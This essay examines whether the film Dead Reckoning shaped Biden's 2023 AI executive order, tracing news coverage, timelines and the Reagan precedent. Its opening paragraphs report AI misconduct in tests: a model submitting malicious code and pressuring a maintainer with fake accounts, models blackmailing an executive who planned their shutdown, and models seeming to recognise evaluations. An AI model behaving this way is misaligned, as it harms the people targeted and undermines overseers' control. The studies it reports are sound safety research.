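
Hanna's remark about hacking has aged worst. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption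 threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. An AI that finds new flaws in cryptography is no longer absurd, though there is still no real AI that can open any system at any moment. In this case, the companies also found the weaknesses first and could warn the US government before anyone else.

The closest parallel to the Entity's pressure on people comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm. It had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks,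 so ordinary users would not have encountered the model in this state. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

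Blackmail by AI has so far appeared mainly in staged experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies and gave them access to company email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and had not seen this behavior in real use. The experiment still supports Mowshowitz's remark about isolated computers, since a model that can read a few emails may find something to use against the person responsible for keeping it isolated.

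The Entity also needs people who help it willingly. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. Asking someone to become an assassin, or a cultist who will infiltrate an American submarine and try to kill Hunt, is a much larger request than asking for a donation, but an AI that talks to millions of people only needs to persuade a few.

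The voice imitation was already realistic when the film came out. Fortune (2023) reported that Bruce Reed, a White House aide, said three seconds of a person's speech were enough to fabricate an entire conversation. Flicks' *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* singled out the scene in which the Entity imitates the voice of Hunt's colleague, because it plays on the fear that people can no longer trust their eyes and ears. The Entity also has to answer Hunt in real time and know what his colleague would say, but neither is far-fetched now.

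Foresight is the least plausible of the Entity's powers, although the plot depends on it most. Some of its predictions are modest, such as that an assassin would turn on her employer after an enemy spared her life, which a good judge of character might also guess. Predicting where several people will be during a fight on a moving train is much harder, because the outcome depends on slips and split-second choices that nobody can observe in advance. More intelligence does not supply that information, and there is little evidence that any AI can forecast individuals in such detail. An AI with the Entity's other powers would hardly need to, since it could watch what people did and change its plans.

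## Did the film change Biden's mind about AI?

Every account of Biden watching *Dead Reckoning* goes back to Bruce Reed, then deputy White House chief of staff. Reed saw the film with him at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and told the Associated Press about it. As Boak and O'Brien reported in *Biden signing new AI order* (2023), Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

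The remark sounds like a joke, and it suggests that Biden was worried before the film started. Reed did not say which weekend it was. He also did not say that Biden mentioned alignment or asked his staff for anything afterwards.

Boak and O'Brien mention the film only briefly, to show that Biden couldn't get away from AI even when he was relaxing. Before that, they describe at much greater length how he had learned about it at work. His science advisers and his cabinet each spent two meetings on AI. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about how AI could explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme weather. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and he heard what voice cloning could do. The reporters link only the fakes to a particular decision, saying they led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated material and watermarking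 it, which means embedding a mark that identifies its source.

### How the story grew

The emphasis began to shift on the day of the signing. Boak and O'Brien's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (2023), an updated version that PBS carried that afternoon, still mentions the film but leaves out the scientists and the sentence about why Biden cared about labelling.

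Two days later, a Fortune headline called the film "a key factor" behind the order. Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in the article, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign it. They also gave most of the reasons to doubt the film's influence. The order had been months in the making, Biden was alarmed about AI before he saw the film, and it was unclear when he had seen it.

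Other outlets went further. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* reported that Reed had described the film's hero as perhaps the man who pushed Biden over the edge, but acknowledged that the film was not the only influence. Gizmodo's *Watching Mission* claimed that Biden's concern about voice cloning grew after he watched the film. That is plausible, since the Entity imitates a voice, but Reed never linked that concern to the film. The Arizona Daily Independent reported that the film had "particularly alarmed" the president. All of these articles relied on the same interview, so together they are no stronger evidence than the interview alone.

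Mowshowitz begins his post *Mission Impossible* by writing that Biden "seems to have become more worried" about AI risk, which is a slightly generous reading of Reed. He later quotes Reed, yet in the closing note he writes that the film made Biden "far more worried about AI alignment". Reed didn't say how much more Biden worried, and the fears he described were mostly about people using AI to deceive other people. An AI that clones a voice for a fraudster may be doing exactly what its user wants, so this is not an alignment failure.

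### What was already under way

Mowshowitz's closing note and the Fortune headline suggest that the film influenced policy, or at least Biden himself. But it may only have added to a concern he already had, or the anecdote may have been just a good story for reporters on the day of a big announcement. One LessWrong commenter called the idea that the film led to the executive order "my favorite conspiracy theory".

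The timeline counts against the first reading. In May 2023, two months before the film came out, Biden told the heads of technology companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". In June he called the technological change AI might bring "staggering", in remarks later quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Thursday's Debate and "Scary AI"* (2024). On 20 June, Boak reported in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (2023) that the office of Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, was preparing a set of federal actions on AI. Senior officials were meeting about it two or three times a week, and the administration already wanted companies to make safety commitments.

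The film opened on 12 July. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made those commitments. A White House fact sheet issued that day, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced that the administration was developing an executive order. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported this at the time, and ABC News (2023) quoted Biden promising more executive action "in the weeks ahead".

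Only one weekend fell between the film's release and that announcement. Biden might have watched it then, or seen an advance copy, but the film cannot have started his staff's work on AI policy, which had been under way since at least June.

The film could still have affected later work on the order. More than three months passed between the fact sheet and the signing on 30 October, and Biden took part in the work. Zients recalled him saying that the government had to move at least as fast as the technology. On 26 October, Biden went over the order with his aides in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70. If he saw the film during those months, it may have made him more impatient or led him to ask different questions. But other people influenced the order too, including Barack Obama, according to aides who spoke to ABC News (Landers and Barr, *How Obama helped President Biden draft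 the AI executive order*, 2023).

The second reading fits Reed's words best, though it leaves open whether the film added a lot or almost nothing. The third is partly compatible with it. Reed had an obvious reason to tell reporters a story that made the president look engaged, but that doesn't mean the story was false.

### What the order required

A few passages in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) could be read as a response to the Entity. The order addressed "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples of such a threat was a model making it possible to evade human control through deception.

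Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the reports had to include any results on whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The Entity does something close to this after it leaves the submarine.

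But the order's priorities differed from the film's. Its initial reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic) during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also called for checks on companies that make custom genetic material, because somebody might use AI to design a biological weapon. Nothing like this happens in *Dead Reckoning*. Other parts of the order covered workers' rights, privacy, discrimination and the government's own use of AI.

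The reporting rules also didn't require companies to be able to shut a model down or to get permission before releasing one, the two requirements a worried viewer might have wanted most. They applied to companies, so they would not have covered the Entity, which began as a secret government weapon.

The passages that do resemble the film have a simpler explanation. In July the seven companies had promised to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and Boak and O'Brien describe the order as building on those commitments. The leading companies were already red-teaming their models. People in the field were also familiar with worries about AI escaping human control long before the film came out, so the drafters did not need to get the idea from it.

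President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Even if the film had influenced the order, its effect on federal rules would have been brief. Trump later returned to one of the same concerns. Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reported in June 2026 that he had signed an order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Less than two weeks earlier, he had refused to sign a similar text because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Presidents of both parties have therefore wanted to know what the most powerful models can do, which makes it less likely that Biden's interest depended on a film.

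### Reagan and *The Day After*

The news about Biden led one LessWrong reader to ask whether making films is an undervalued way to influence American policy. Another offered the pandemic film *Contagion* as an example, without naming a policy it had changed. The best example anyone gave was *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war with the Soviet Union destroys Lawrence, Kansas.

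President Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before ABC broadcast it. He wrote in that day's *Diary Entry* (1983) that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". This is much better evidence than Reed's remark about Biden, because it is the president's own account, written the same day.

It still doesn't show that *The Day After* changed what Reagan did. He went on to write that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which he could have written before he saw the film. Gizmodo concludes that he thought the film validated his tough policy towards the Soviet Union. The political scientist Beth Fischer gives it more weight. She thinks it was one of several shocks that autumn that led Reagan to take a more conciliatory line from January 1984. The others included a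 briefing on American plans for nuclear war and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow.

Fischer's account is the more interesting precedent for Biden, because a film could similarly make a danger easier to imagine for a president who was already hearing about it from his advisers. But Fischer can point to a change in policy that came after the film and needs explaining, while Biden's policy was already on its way when he saw the film.

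### How people used the anecdote

Critics of the executive order made use of the story. Taylor Millard wrote for InsideSources, a news service, that it might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise" and that the film had reportedly left Biden "shaken". Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Millard that she didn't understand why people's minds went to films like this. She thought people had few examples of their own to replace "that 'Terminator' feeling".

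Tews has a point about films in general. If a president decided that AI was dangerous because of what the Entity does, he would be making the mistake Yudkowsky described, treating an invented event as real. But the critics' case against the order didn't depend on whether the film had influenced Biden. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Millard that the order was a back door to regulating computing and would hold America back in its race with China. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed what the order said about discrimination in housing and policing, which has nothing to do with *Dead Reckoning*.

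In June 2024, before that year's first presidential debate, the Center for AI Policy, a group advocating stricter rules, published a summary of a memo arguing that both candidates found AI frightening. As evidence of concern in Biden's White House, it quoted Reed from the same interview on the fake images and voice cloning, not on the film. It also quoted Trump, who called AI "so scary" and said he could not tell a fake video of himself promoting a product from a real one. Biden and Trump had both seen AI imitate them, which was probably more disturbing than watching a fictional AI threaten someone else.

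### What would settle it

The date Biden watched the film should be the easiest fact to establish. White House staff keep a log of the president's day, and the *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) records his activities almost minute by minute. A similar log of Biden's weekends at Camp David might show when he watched *Dead Reckoning*, or at least narrow down the possible dates.

Showing that the film mattered would take more evidence. Successive drafts of the order could reveal whether the passages on self-replication and human control were there before Biden saw it. If they were added afterwards, notes or emails from Reed's and Zients' offices might show who asked for them and why. A memo in which Biden told his staff to find out whether something like the Entity could really happen would be strong evidence that the film had an effect. If the passages were already in a draft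 from early July, Mowshowitz's claim would be doubtful, although the film might still have made Biden more eager to sign.

Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, though some may stay closed longer. Reed could clear up much of this sooner if someone asked him which weekend Biden watched the film and what Biden told his staff the following Monday.
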